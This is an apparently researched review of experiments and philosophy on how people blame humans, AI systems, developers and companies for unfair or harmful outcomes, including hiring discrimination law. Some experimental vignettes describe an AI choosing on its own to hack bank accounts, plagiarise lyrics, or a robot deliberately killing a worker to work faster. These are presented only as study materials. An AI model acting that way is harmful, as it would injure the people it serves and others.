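|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Machine, all descriptions combined | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Machine with low agency | 0.22 | 0.38 |

Intention mattered almost twice as much as harm when people judged the human, and about three quarters as much as harm when they judged the machines. This supports a milder version of the rule, in which people consider both intention and harm but weigh them differently for humans and machines.

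People judged machines more like humans when they perceived the machines as having more agency. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between judgments of humans and machines by averaging the difference in predicted wrongness over all combinations of harm and intention. The gap was 0.068 for machines with low perceived agency and 0.030 for those with high perceived agency. Perceived experience had no consistent effect.

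These results depend partly on how Zhang and colleagues simplified their model. They dropped the terms that were not significant in both versions but did not recalculate the remaining coefficients. One dropped term reduces the effect of intention for machines with high agency. With that term included, agency barely changes the effect of intention at the median level of harm, though it still reduces the effect of harm.

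With all the dropped terms included, agency narrows the gap only for machines that also seem able to feel, from about 0.10 to 0.04. For machines that seem unable to feel, the gap stays at about 0.06. The estimates for the dropped terms are imprecise, so these figures don't refute the original finding, but they make it less certain that agency alone is enough to narrow the gap.

### What this means for AI agents

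If perceived agency does explain the difference, people should judge AI systems more like humans as the systems plan more and act more independently. They would then be more forgiving of an AI agent's accidents but harsher about unfairness that seems deliberate.

People may not yet see enough agency in AI for this to happen. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 26 entities, including 14 AI systems. Participants generally saw low to moderate agency in the AI systems. Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, scored highest of these, about the same as a chicken. Many of the other systems, such as Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, do fairly limited tasks, so an agent that can complete a long project by itself might score higher.

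People don't always hold a system more responsible when they see more agency in it. Ladak and colleagues measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for an entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. The game-playing AI Cicero scored relatively low, while Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored highest among the AI systems, at about the level of a chimpanzee. People may think more about responsibility when a machine could kill someone than when it only plays a game.

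Agency and experience are also hard to separate in practice. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 2,702 participants, that described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling the AI sentient made it seem more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the effect of calling it autonomous on how sentient it seemed. People might therefore see a chatbot that expresses feelings as more able to act on its own and judge it more like a human, but the experiments did not measure wrongness or blame. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covered 36 studies and similarly found that human-like behavior encourages people to see machines as moral agents.

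The most direct evidence comes from Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking experiments, in which participants blamed the AI much more if it had chosen the crime itself than if the user had ordered it. The hacking caused financial losses in both cases, so people who judged machines only by outcomes would have blamed the AI about equally. Participants also rated the AI as better able to foresee the outcome when it had chosen the method (69 versus 52 out of 100). In an earlier experiment in the series, 26% of participants' written explanations referred to intention or foresight.

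Human hackers received about 87 points of blame when the AI told them to hack the accounts and 94 when they chose to do it themselves. The gap between human and AI hackers was about 40 points when they followed orders but only 20 when they made the choice. The gap may have narrowed partly because the human ratings were already close to the maximum of 100. Participants may also have assumed that a person could refuse an order and an AI could not. If people judge discrimination in the same way, a recruiter who follows orders to apply an employer's biased criteria would receive far more blame than an AI agent that does the same, and the gap would be smaller if each had devised the criteria independently.

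## Who is blamed when a machine treats people unfairly?

When a machine treats people unfairly, observers usually blame the people and companies behind it more than the machine. Researchers disagree about whether the machine's involvement reduces that blame. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, describes a case at Stanford Medical Center in 2020. When the hospital began giving priority access to COVID-19 vaccines, only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses. Many of the residents were working on the front line, yet some administrators and remote workers were given priority. The hospital's leaders apologized and attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms", and protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks".

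People had designed that algorithm and approved its list. The algorithm served as a scapegoat if anger at it made the doctors less angry with those people, but not if they were just as angry with those people as they would have been anyway.

### Dividing blame or rating it

Researchers measure blame in two ways. Some ask participants to divide 100% of the blame among the parties, so any blame they give the algorithm reduces what is left for everyone else. Others ask participants to rate each party separately, so they can blame everyone fully or nobody at all.

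When people must divide a fixed total of blame, a machine can look like a scapegoat even if they blame the humans as much as before. Suppose an observer rates a company's blame for a biased hiring algorithm at 6 out of 7 and the algorithm's at 0. She then learns that the algorithm devised its own criteria, so she raises its rating to 2 and leaves the company's at 6. If she had to express these ratings as percentages of the total blame, the company's share would fall from 100% to 75%, although she blames it just as much.

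A fixed total also forces people to assign 100% of the blame, even if they think the biased list was nobody's fault. With separate scales, they could give every party a zero.

### Companies and developers

Hidalgo and colleagues asked about the chain of command in some of their scenarios. In three of these, a marketer or an AI marketing system designs an advertisement that shocks the public, such as one that uses addiction to illustrate a love of fashion. Participants said whether the marketer or the company was more responsible, and which should respond to the public. Their answers moved towards the company when an AI had designed the advertisement.

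Respondents also placed blame higher up the hierarchy when an AI songwriter plagiarized lyrics from lesser-known artists than when a human songwriter did. That case is about fairness, whereas the advertisements were merely offensive. Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that AI removes a "firewall", because managers can pass blame to an employee more easily than to a program.

These questions measured blame for one party relative to the other, so more blame for one counted as less for the other. The answers could have shifted because people blamed the company more, or only because they blamed the AI less than the human.

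People seem willing to judge a company as an agent in its own right. In Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), an employee, a company or a robot uses a fertilizer that can pollute the groundwater. Each of the 513 participants read about only one of these agents, so they did not have to divide blame among them. Average ratings of wrongness did not differ significantly between the three agents, but depended strongly on whether the agent knew about the risk. The scenario involved harm to people's health, not unfairness.

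Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022), in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had participants rate an AI system, its developers and the company using it separately. In their first experiment, 276 Americans read about George, a factory robot that kills a worker called Lucy. Depending on the version, George killed her on purpose because he could work faster without her, by accident after a malfunction, or for no stated reason. The table shows a combined score for blame, condemnation and deserved punishment, from 1 to 7.

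| Version of the story | George | Company | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On purpose | 4.35 | 5.33 | 6.13 |
| By accident | 2.93 | 5.52 | 5.94 |
| No stated reason | 3.49 | 5.57 | 5.84 |

Developers received the most blame in every version. George received much more blame when he acted on purpose, but the company and the developers did not receive significantly less. Blame for George was also almost uncorrelated with blame for the company (r = 0.04) and for the developers (r = 0.02). Participants who blamed the robot evidently didn't blame the company or the developers any less.

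This experiment is about a death, but Lima and colleagues' research on discrimination also suggests that the total amount of blame is not fixed. Evidence of discrimination led people to blame developers and users more, without blaming the system less.

### Making the programmers visible

Reminding people that humans programmed a machine can also make them judge the machine itself more strictly. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 Americans a story about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one miner. Each participant judged one of four agents.

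| Agent | Permissible to divert the train, or program the robot to do so | Should do so |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that the company's engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The second and third rows describe the same robot doing the same thing, but mentioning the engineers reduced the share of people who found the action permissible by about nine percentage points. Chen and Xie suggest that people hold programmers to stricter standards because programmers have time to think, unlike someone standing at the track.

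The differences are modest. Permissibility ratings differed significantly between the two robots (p = 0.029), but the difference between the engineers and the robot described without mention of engineers narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.053). The study also concerned harm and measured what people considered permissible, not whom they would blame. Because each participant judged only one agent, it can't show a trade-off between judgments of the robot and judgments of its makers.

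The closest comparison for unfairness is the programmer study by Bigman and colleagues, in which a biased algorithm caused more outrage if it came from a sexist company than from an egalitarian one. Both studies suggest that people use what they know about the makers to judge the machine. A company that keeps its programmers out of sight may therefore protect both its staff and its product from criticism.

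### The person nearest the machine

Blame can also fall on someone with little control over the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and its makers.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot switched off and the pilots lost control. Public attention focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automated flying had given them little practice handling such an emergency. The equivalent in hiring might be a recruiter who has ten minutes to approve an algorithm's ranking of 500 applicants and later has to explain why nobody from one ethnic group got an interview.

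Experiments on driving partly support Elish's idea. In a study of almost 5,000 people, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, participants blamed human drivers more than automated ones when both had made mistakes. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) report in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that the pattern is reversed for crashes with a single driver, where people blame a self-driving car more than a human who causes a comparable crash. They add that nobody yet knows why. Perhaps people expect the human in a shared car to catch the machine's mistakes.

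Neither finding shows that people blame operators for things outside their control, because the human drivers in the shared cars had made mistakes too. To test Elish's idea, researchers would need to vary how much control the operator had. The studies also concern physical harm. A recruiter who approves a biased list may receive less blame than a careless driver, since a biased list can look reasonable to anyone who sees only a few names.

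Meier and colleagues ran three studies, with 628 participants in total, on people and machines that act independently but contribute to the same harm. In the last study, people who blamed one party more blamed the other less, whichever of the two was human. This would mean that one party's fault partly excuses the other if participants rated each party separately, but it would follow automatically if they were dividing a fixed total of blame. None of the scenarios was about unfairness, so the studies don't show whether people would blame a biased recruiter less when an algorithm was also biased.

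### Does a more human-like AI make a better scapegoat?

Joo ran three studies to test whether people blame an AI more, and the humans around it less, when the AI seems to have a mind. In the first, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents. Several stories involved unfair treatment, including one about an AI with discriminatory attitudes towards people with disabilities and one about an AI that gave vaccines first to people of high social status. Participants divided up the responsibility, giving an average of 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI.

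Participants also rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale. Each extra point was associated with assigning about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and 2.9 percentage points less to the company. The shares assigned to the programmer and the government did not change significantly.

In the other two studies, Joo varied how human the AI seemed. The second study combined the vaccine story with one about an AI that censors important news. One version of the vaccine story introduced the AI as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. The third study concerns harm, because its AI shows violent videos to a three-year-old. The human-like version of that AI is called Tony and likes to play the guitar.

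| Study | How participants assigned responsibility | AI: human-like vs. plain | Company: human-like AI vs. plain AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (163 people) | Separate ratings from 1 to 7 | 3.03 vs. 2.36 | 6.04 vs. 5.63 |
| 3 (101 people) | Shares of 100% | 10.2% vs. 5.8% | 23.2% vs. 29.5% |

With both methods, participants blamed the AI more when it seemed human, but they blamed the company less only when they had to divide a fixed total of blame. When they rated the AI and the company separately, they blamed the company slightly more if the AI seemed human, though the difference was not significant. Joo acknowledges that the results depend on the method and calls for caution.

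The third study is also weaker than it looks because Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The p values were 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company. An ordinary two-tailed test would double them, and neither result would be significant. Joo's studies therefore provide fairly good evidence that people blame a human-like AI, but not that they blame the company less.

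Blame can shift away from people even when participants rate each party separately. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking experiments, participants blamed the user much less when the AI had chosen the crime, but the user had also done less wrong. Participants may therefore have judged each party by what it did, rather than making the AI a scapegoat for blame the user still deserved.

### Delegating an unfair choice

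In economic games, people can escape punishment by letting someone else make an unfair choice. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 points each to A and B and 1 point each to the two C players. In some sessions, A could also let B decide, and B would gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the C players could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others, in any combination. C did not have to use all seven, so C could punish B more without punishing A less.

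If A delegated and B chose the unfair split, the C players mainly punished B and hardly punished A. The A players delegated three times as often when the C players could punish as when they couldn't, which suggests that many wanted to avoid punishment. In a version with ten rounds, the C players did not learn to punish delegation more, and the A players delegated more and more often.

In another version, A could delegate only to a computerized die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. Delegating to the die also reduced A's punishment, but less than delegating to a person did. Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people punish a player according to how much that player's action raised the chance of an unfair result, relative to what others did. This measure predicted punishment better than a dislike of inequality or a response to intentions.

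Delegation can shift blame even when it makes a fair outcome impossible. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports that selfish players were punished less, and earned more, if they acted through an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair splits. The intermediary received extra punishment for choosing between the splits, but not for merely starting a random draw between them. People seem to blame someone only if that person made some sort of choice, even one with no fair option. A hiring algorithm may look more like someone choosing or more like a random draw, depending on how the employer describes it.

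All of these intermediaries were people or dice. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared people with an algorithm directly. Participants had five minutes to solve ten logic puzzles. They could then let their own score affect another participant's pay, or use a substitute's score. The substitute was either another participant or an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. Afterwards, the affected participant could raise or cut the delegator's pay.

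When the task was done well, delegators fared equally well whether they had given it to a person or an algorithm. When it was done badly, they fared significantly better if they had given it to the algorithm. Participants judged only the delegator, so they were not dividing a fixed amount of punishment between the delegator and the substitute. They couldn't punish the algorithm either, so no one received some of the punishment that a delegator would have received after a person's failure. Feier and colleagues suggest that people may think a delegator has less control over a machine's failure than over a person's.

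The affected participants lost money through poor performance, not an unfair split. An experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp, which Feier and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing unfairness. Players in a dictator game shared the decision with either a person or a machine, and they felt about equally responsible and guilty in both cases. But this is evidence of how selfish players judge themselves, and others may judge them differently.

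Leniency towards delegators could encourage misconduct. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that people were more likely to cheat when they delegated a task to a machine, and that over 80% cheated if they could just set it a goal. However, participants in Feier and colleagues' experiment don't seem to have expected leniency, because they were about as willing to delegate to a person as to the algorithm.

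### Acting on selfish advice

Many people use AI for advice and then make the decision themselves. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested whether such advice works as an excuse. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, some read advice from a person or from GPT-4 that recommended either the selfish or the generous option.

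A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these decisions. For each one, they could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. They could not punish the adviser, so they had no fixed total to divide between the two. The table shows the average number of points they spent punishing selfish decisions.

| Advice before the selfish decision | From a person | From AI |
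|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| To be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

With no advice, the average was 5.41. Selfish advice partly excused people, and ignoring generous advice led to harsher judgments, but whether the advice came from AI or a person hardly mattered. After selfish advice, the estimated difference between the two was 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about a third of a point either way, which is good evidence that any difference is small.

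Part of this effect may be a reward for following advice of any kind, since people also punished generous decision-makers slightly more if they had ignored advice to be selfish. But the gap in punishment between following and ignoring advice was much larger for selfish decisions (1.8 points) than for generous ones (0.5 points).

The source of the advice did make a difference when participants divided responsibility on a single scale, from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When a decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI, so participants assigned slightly more responsibility to decision-makers who had listened to an AI. Participants were dividing a fixed total, and a two-point difference may be too small to affect what people will pay to punish someone.

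The experiment involved a selfish division of money, so it is more relevant to unfairness than most research on shared blame. But the decision-makers took nothing the charity had earned, so some participants may have seen the selfish option as ungenerous rather than unfair. Leib and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Feier and colleagues, because someone who takes advice still makes the final choice, unlike someone who delegates.

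### Removing the AI from the list

A court cannot order an AI system to pay damages, so a jury has to assign its share of the fault to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested who receives that share in a November 2026 experiment with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each considered two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping scam, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. All four accidents concern unintentional harm rather than unfairness.

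The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Jurors did so more often when the deployer had contributed to the harm. For example, they gave the AI some fault in 37% of answers about the data loss case, compared with 10% of answers about the diet plan, where the deployer had done nothing to cause the harm.

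The second round shows how much depends on what counts as a fair way to reassign the AI's share. Suppose a juror first gives the victim a share of s and the AI a share of a. If the deployer should answer for its AI, the victim's share should stay at s. If everyone's share should grow in proportion, it should become 100 · s / (100 − a). One juror's answers for the leaked manuscript differed from both:

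| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The juror's first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In many US states, courts reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Under this juror's second answer, the victim of a $100,000 injury would receive $75,000, compared with $90,000 if the deployer had taken over the AI's share.

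The researchers call this shift of fault to the victim or the user "blame leakage". It occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%) by the first standard, but in only 26 of 95 (27%) by the second. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because most of it comes from jurors who kept the remaining shares roughly in proportion, which is reasonable if they had never thought that the deployer should answer for everything the AI did.

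Even the 27% may be too high. No group of jurors repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency. Jurors also had to reassign the AI's share because the blame had to add up to a fixed total. If they had rated each party separately, some might have blamed the other parties no more than before.

The experiment provides some support for the path model of blame. When two parties had both caused harm unintentionally, jurors usually gave at least as much fault to the one with more of a duty or ability to prevent it (in 84% of pairs, compared with the 58% expected if they had assigned their shares at random). But jurors who generally saw more of a mind in AI were not clearly more inclined to blame it (the correlations were only about 0.1). In Joo's first study, the correlations were close to 0.4, perhaps because participants rated the mind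 of the particular AI in the story rather than the minds of AI systems they use every day.

### Discrimination law in late 2026

Juries in accident cases look for carelessness, but a job applicant in the United States can win a discrimination case without showing that anyone was careless or prejudiced. The Supreme Court established this principle in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* in 1971. Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than White workers, and the company had not shown that they predicted job performance. The Court ruled against the company, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

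Lawyers call this unequal effect disparate impact, and Congress wrote the rule into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The applicant first has to show that a particular hiring practice affects one group much more than others. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. In principle, the test is the same whether a manager or an algorithm applied the practice. The liability study by Bigman and colleagues has little bearing on these cases because it concerned intentional discrimination.

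The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rule. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give enforcing it low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about discrimination at work, then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. None of this changed the 1991 law or overturned *Griggs*, so applicants can still sue employers themselves.

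They may also be able to sue the software company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, and none of them hired him. In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, dismissed his claim that Workday had intentionally discriminated but allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed. She reasoned that Workday could count as the employers' agent if its software did part of their screening, and that the law should not treat software differently from a person reading résumés in an office.

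In May 2025, Lin let the age discrimination claims in *Mobley v. Workday* proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but both make it harder for software companies to argue that only the employer can be liable. This brings the law closer to the public's tendency to blame developers.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a 2026 Colorado law that replaced the state's earlier AI Act. When someone sues under the state's discrimination law over an important decision that an automated system influenced, the new law divides responsibility between the system's developers and the companies that deploy it, according to their relative fault. A court therefore has much the same task as the mock jurors in their second round, except that the law does not include the victim or the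 AI among the parties who share responsibility.

The European Union has amended its AI Act to delay its main rules for automated hiring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The act classifies recruitment software as high-risk, so developers will have to check their training data for bias and employers will have to assign trained people to oversee the system.

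European laws against discrimination still apply in the meantime, including to rules that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software released from December 9, 2026, will do little for rejected applicants. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries and damaged property without proof of negligence, but discrimination alone does not count as damage. Until the postponed duties apply, the AI Act does not require employers to give recruiters who check an algorithm's list the training or authority to overrule it.

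## Is it justified to blame humans more than machines for unfairness?

Blaming a biased manager more than a biased algorithm can be justified, because a manager can act from ill will and a program that scores applications almost certainly cannot. But this reason applies only to managers who did act from ill will, and it doesn't excuse the company that chose the program.

Experiments can show how people assign blame, but not whether that blame is justified. For example, some participants in Niemi and Young's studies blamed the victims of violent crimes, but that doesn't mean the victims were at fault. An argument that people should blame the manager more also needs a moral premise about when blame is appropriate.

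Psychology can still expose a factual mistake behind a judgment. Someone may be lenient towards a hiring algorithm because they think a program can't copy the prejudice in past decisions. They are wrong about the program, and learning this should change their judgment.

### Can people trust their intuitions about blame?

Philosophers often test moral premises against intuitions about particular cases, so it matters where those intuitions come from. Haidt thinks people mostly reach a moral verdict first and find reasons for it afterward. He interviewed people about a story of secret, consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, and many still condemned the act after they ran out of reasons. If observers condemn the manager in the same way, the reasons they give don't reliably show why they blame him.

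Critics question both the finding and its implications. In 2015, Edward Royzman and his colleagues found that many participants doubted that the siblings would escape harm, so they did have a reason for their judgment. A reason that someone finds after making a judgment may still be a good one, just as a mathematician may guess a theorem long before proving it.

The psychologist Joshua Greene uses the origins of moral intuitions to decide which ones to trust. Most people refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. Greene's brain-imaging research linked this refusal to quick emotional responses, and he argued that these are triggered by physical contact, which has no moral importance. The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the argument depends entirely on this last claim, which is a moral claim that can't be settled by brain scans.

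In 2014, Greene compared intuitions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for familiar scenes and badly for unusual ones. People have long experience of prejudiced bosses but very little of hiring algorithms, so on this view their mild reaction to the algorithm deserves less trust than their anger at the manager. But the comparison doesn't show whether the reaction to the algorithm is too mild or too strong. People who reason carefully instead still need moral starting points, which presumably come from other intuitions.

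The philosopher Isaac Wiegman made a narrower argument in 2017 about anger and punishment. If anger evolved because punishing cheats had good results, people would feel that cheats deserve punishment for its own sake whether or not they do, so the feeling is poor evidence that they do. But a concern with fairness may also have evolved because reciprocity had good results, and few people would take that as a reason to stop believing that excluding an ethnic group is wrong. It seems more sensible to keep such intuitions as starting points and look for further support, for example in an account of what makes discrimination wrong.

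### What makes discrimination wrong?

In the broadest sense, to discriminate against someone is to disadvantage them because of a trait they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes two ways to read "because". If it refers to a motive, the trait must be among the discriminator's reasons, and a scoring program might not have reasons. If it refers to a cause, the trait only has to explain the disadvantage. A program could then discriminate without any data on ethnicity, for instance by giving lower scores to people from districts where an ethnic group lives. Neither reading makes discrimination wrong by definition, so philosophers have to explain what makes it wrong.

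Some philosophers think discrimination is wrong because of the discriminator's attitudes. Larry Alexander originally said the wrong lies in falsely believing that the victim has less moral worth than other people. Benjamin Eidelson's version is broader and covers anyone who fails to give the victim's interests equal weight when deciding what to do. A manager who dislikes an ethnic group commits this wrong, but an algorithm doesn't weigh anybody's interests. Executives who bought the algorithm and never checked how it treats different groups may well have disregarded the applicants' interests, but in that case the executives committed the wrong. A manager who applied head office's criteria in good faith might not have committed it.

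Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and that harm matters more when it falls on people who are already badly off. Many small acts of discrimination across a society can add up to a serious disadvantage. Job applicants lose the same jobs whether a manager or an algorithm rejects them, so on his view the wrong is the same.

The usual objection to the harm account is a case without harm. A boss fires a woman because he dislikes women, but she soon finds a better-paid job, never learns his motive and suffers no distress. Many people still think he wronged her. A defender of the account can judge the actor separately from the act and reply that the boss has a terrible character but did nothing impermissible.

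Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as having lower worth. Whether an act is demeaning depends on its social meaning and on the discriminator's power over the victim, and the discriminator need not intend to demean anyone. Rejecting everyone from a long-excluded ethnic group is demeaning in a way that rejecting everyone with a three-syllable surname is not. A company has power over applicants whether it uses a manager or an algorithm to choose among them, so the algorithm's decisions can be as demeaning as the manager's.

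This account also has a weak point. Suppose a tourist uses a word without knowing it is a slur, and nobody is hurt. It is hard to say what was wrong with using it, which suggests that social meaning matters mainly because of the harm or attitudes that usually accompany it. People might also reasonably see contempt in a manager's decisions but only a technical fault in an algorithm's.

| Source of the wrong | Prejudiced manager | Algorithm with the same results |
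|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | The manager disregards the applicants' equal worth | None in the algorithm, though the people who deployed it may show disregard |
| Harm | The applicants lose a fair chance of a job | The same loss |
| Demeaning treatment | The decisions mark the group as inferior | The same, if people can reasonably read that message in them |

Someone who accepts both the harm and attitude accounts will consider the manager's act worse, because it combines the same harm with contempt.

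Maninger and Shank found that people rated unfair acts by humans and machines about equally wrong. This makes sense if an unfair act is wrong because it harms or demeans someone. If it is wrong because of the actor's attitudes, participants either made a mistake or were thinking of the people behind the machines.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a general reason to judge a human and a machine differently even when we judge their acts the same. He argues that a person's motives usually affect how much praise or blame they deserve, but not whether the act is permissible. For example, saving a drowning stranger just for the reward is permissible, though less admirable. But Scanlon treats discrimination as an exception. An employer may be free to dismiss someone for many reasons, but the dismissal is wrong if the reason is that she is a woman.

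### Ill will, control and knowledge

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) gives the most influential modern account of blame. He asked whether people could still blame each other if earlier causes determined everything they did, and approached the question through emotions such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. Mason's *Attitudes, Reactive* (2013) explains that these reactive attitudes respond to the good, ill or indifferent will people show each other. A passenger on a crowded bus will resent someone who stamps on their toe deliberately much more than someone who loses their balance and treads on it.

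According to Strawson, people give up resentment for two kinds of reason. The first is that a normal adult has an excuse, such as not knowing what they were doing. The second is that the agent is not an appropriate target of resentment, as with a very young child, so people think instead about how to manage or treat them. A manager who received false figures from head office has an excuse. The algorithm is exempt in much the same way as the child, so it makes sense to repair it without resenting it.

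Resentment comes naturally, but that doesn't make it fair. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites the philosopher Kate Manne's point that reactive attitudes, such as resentment, often follow differences in power and keep vulnerable groups subordinate. Colleagues may feel more resentment toward an employee who complains about the excluded applicants than toward the manager who excluded them. People need some standard besides the feeling itself to tell whether resentment is deserved.

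Philosophers commonly hold that someone is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. According to the path model of blame, people consider similar questions when they judge blame, so ordinary judgments at least address the right considerations. Both conditions are harder to apply when a machine learns from experience.

### Responsibility gaps

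Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. An instruction manual gives a machine's operator this knowledge by telling them what the machine will do, and so transfers control to them.

This arrangement doesn't work for machines that learn. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and his company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Some systems learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over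 such machines to be responsible for what they do, and calls this the responsibility gap.

The argument is weaker for a biased hiring algorithm. The company can't predict the score of every applicant, but it can compare acceptance rates for different ethnic groups before it starts using the program and every month afterwards. It can therefore foresee this kind of failure, even if it can't foresee each instance. Matthias makes a similar allowance in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning.

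Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The more the aircraft makes its own decisions, the less reasonable it is to hold its programmers or the commanding officer responsible, yet it is hard to see how the aircraft could be held responsible either. Sparrow thinks this makes such weapons unethical, because respect for the enemy requires that someone accept responsibility for each death, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why the death happened.

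A job rejection is much less serious than a bombing, but applicants also have some claim to know who turned them down and why. However, the problem Sparrow describes arises only for machines that act on their own goals and values. A program that turns résumés into star ratings does not, so the company cannot use the program's autonomy as an excuse.

A further gap concerns punishment. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people naturally look for someone guilty to punish when something terrible happens. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. The robots won't deserve punishment, because they lack the necessary mental states. Their makers often won't either, because they neither intended the harm nor were reckless or grossly negligent, and each member of a large team bears little of any remaining fault. People will then want retribution when no one deserves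 it. Insurance or strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, can compensate the victims, but neither satisfies the desire for punishment.

A believer in retribution could answer that no guilty person has escaped, so there is no gap to worry about. Danaher accepts this but thinks the unsatisfied desire to punish is dangerous because people may direct it at a scapegoat. He also warns that companies could design robots to look human to draw blame away from themselves. Joo's experiments suggest that human-like AI attracts more blame, but it is unclear whether the company then receives less.

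Danaher's argument may fit discrimination less well than physical injury. He assumes that people will be eager to punish, but the outrage deficit makes this less likely. In hiring, people may demand too little accountability, even when someone in the company deserves blame.

### Who has to answer for the algorithm?

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a careful truck driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but he would be callous to shrug and drive on. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took their child's safety seriously.

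Kiener proposes that someone must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything right. With an autonomous vehicle, this could include the engineers who wrote the software, the testers, the staff who checked that it met legal standards and the person using it. A similar group of people builds, checks and uses a hiring program.

Other philosophers deny that the truck driver has to answer for the death, because the accident did not reflect any judgment of his. And if ten people have to answer for a biased program, each may blame the other nine. Kiener acknowledges that dealing with so much responsibility is difficult in practice.

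Having to answer for something is also different from deserving blame for it. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), the person in charge of an AI agent first has to give reasons for what they did, and blame remains possible only if those reasons don't justify or excuse their conduct. A company that tested its program thoroughly may have an excuse, but one that never compared acceptance rates will struggle to find one.

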